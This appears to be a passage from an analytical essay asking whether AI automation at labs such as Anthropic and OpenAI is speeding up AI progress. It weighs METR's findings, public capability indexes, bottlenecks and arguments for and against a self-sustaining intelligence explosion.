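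METR's result is compatible with the steady public index. Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any company, while METR followed one company and included models that nobody outside it can use. The two indexes probably also cover different skills. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's existing trend, but on Anthropic's index the model represented about six months of progress in two. His best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and work by agents, and Epoch AI's to advanced mathematics. If he is right, Anthropic's index may exaggerate general progress, though programming is the more relevant skill for automating AI research.

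### Why automation has grown faster than progress

Even if METR is right, a 1.7-fold gain from AI is small compared with the 12-fold productivity that some employees report. Amdahl's law shows what bottlenecks would explain the difference. For each possible speed-up of the accelerated work, the table gives the share of the original development time that must have stayed at its old speed:

| AI makes the accelerated work | Share that did not speed up |
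|---|---|
| 12 times as fast | 55% |
| 4 times as fast | 45% |
| 2 times as fast | 18% |

If employees' estimates are roughly right, about half of development time has not become shorter, and even infinitely fast AI help could make the whole process only about twice as fast as it was without AI. If employees actually work only twice as fast, the bottleneck is much smaller, so much of the gap could be measurement error.

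Poor measurement affects OpenAI's figures in the same way. If an agent workday were worth as much as a human one, 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday would raise total research labour to 4.1 times the human amount. With a stepping-on-toes exponent of 0.5, progress would be twice as fast. If an agent workday were worth a tenth as much, progress would be only 14 per cent faster. Some of the extra output also has little to do with better models. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error in Anthropic's software, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. This did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on the fixes without Claude.

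**The delay before gains appear** probably explains much of what the public index shows. OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its staff only after the start of June 2026. By 7 August, the company was assessing what Astra could do, so most of that summer's work came too late to affect the model's architecture or pretraining. Improvements that agents helped to find will appear in later models. Such a delay can hide a recent acceleration but not a long-standing one. If every model comes out four months after it is ready, the public trend is four months late but just as steep.

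Serial steps cause part of this delay, and they can also limit the pace permanently. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents can greatly speed up small experiments, but the developer still has to test at full scale which results hold.

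METR looked at limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months. The published summary does not mention the length of training runs. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

Scarce compute would explain why adding many more agents does not produce a proportional increase in useful experiments. In the week after OpenAI's August safety restrictions took effect, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models used 59 per cent fewer chips, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other work ready for those chips, which fits a shortage of compute but doesn't show how valuable that work was. Anthropic similarly reports far more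 ideas for new projects and tools than it has the capacity to pursue. That capacity includes people's attention as well as chips, and code review has become a bottleneck there too.

The index could keep rising at a steady pace even while AI contributes a lot, if research problems are getting harder. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, developers need more and more research effort to keep gaining 14 points a year. AI may have supplied some of that extra effort, in which case progress would have slowed without it. The index alone cannot show whether it did, because nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have done in 2026 without help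 from AI.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the public data are too coarse to separate their effects. Delay is the easiest to test. If it is the main reason for the gap, the public index should rise clearly above its trend once models developed with heavy use of agents are released. If the main reason is scarce compute or long training runs, the index should stay close to its trend even as AI does more of the work.

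### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

A company can work twice as fast with AI and still be far from an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, two months before METR's findings, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One way to read this is that each improvement now leads, through AI's own work, to further improvements only 10 to 20 per cent as large, whereas a self-sustaining loop would need 100 per cent. At 10 to 20 per cent, the successive improvements shrink, and their total, including the original gain, is between 1.11 and 1.25 times that gain (1/(1 − 0.1) and 1/(1 − 0.2)).

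Naam based his case partly on OpenAI's data, which show agents automating only short pieces of research, and partly on diminishing returns. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up. METR's findings weaken that last point, at least for Anthropic, but do not refute the others. One would expect a one-time doubling if AI made researchers more productive but the loop were still weak. METR did report a lack of strong diminishing returns, which counts against his argument about them, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence.

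People who expect a rapid acceleration put more weight on the trend in automation. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The share of work that AI does, however, does not show how much faster new models would arrive, because the last tasks to be automated may be the ones that hold up all the others.

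The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. He says that in both fields AI can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. An automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work each week. But as Greenblatt noted, mathematics needs no experiments. The final check on a new pretraining method is a large training run, which takes as long however quickly the researcher had the idea.
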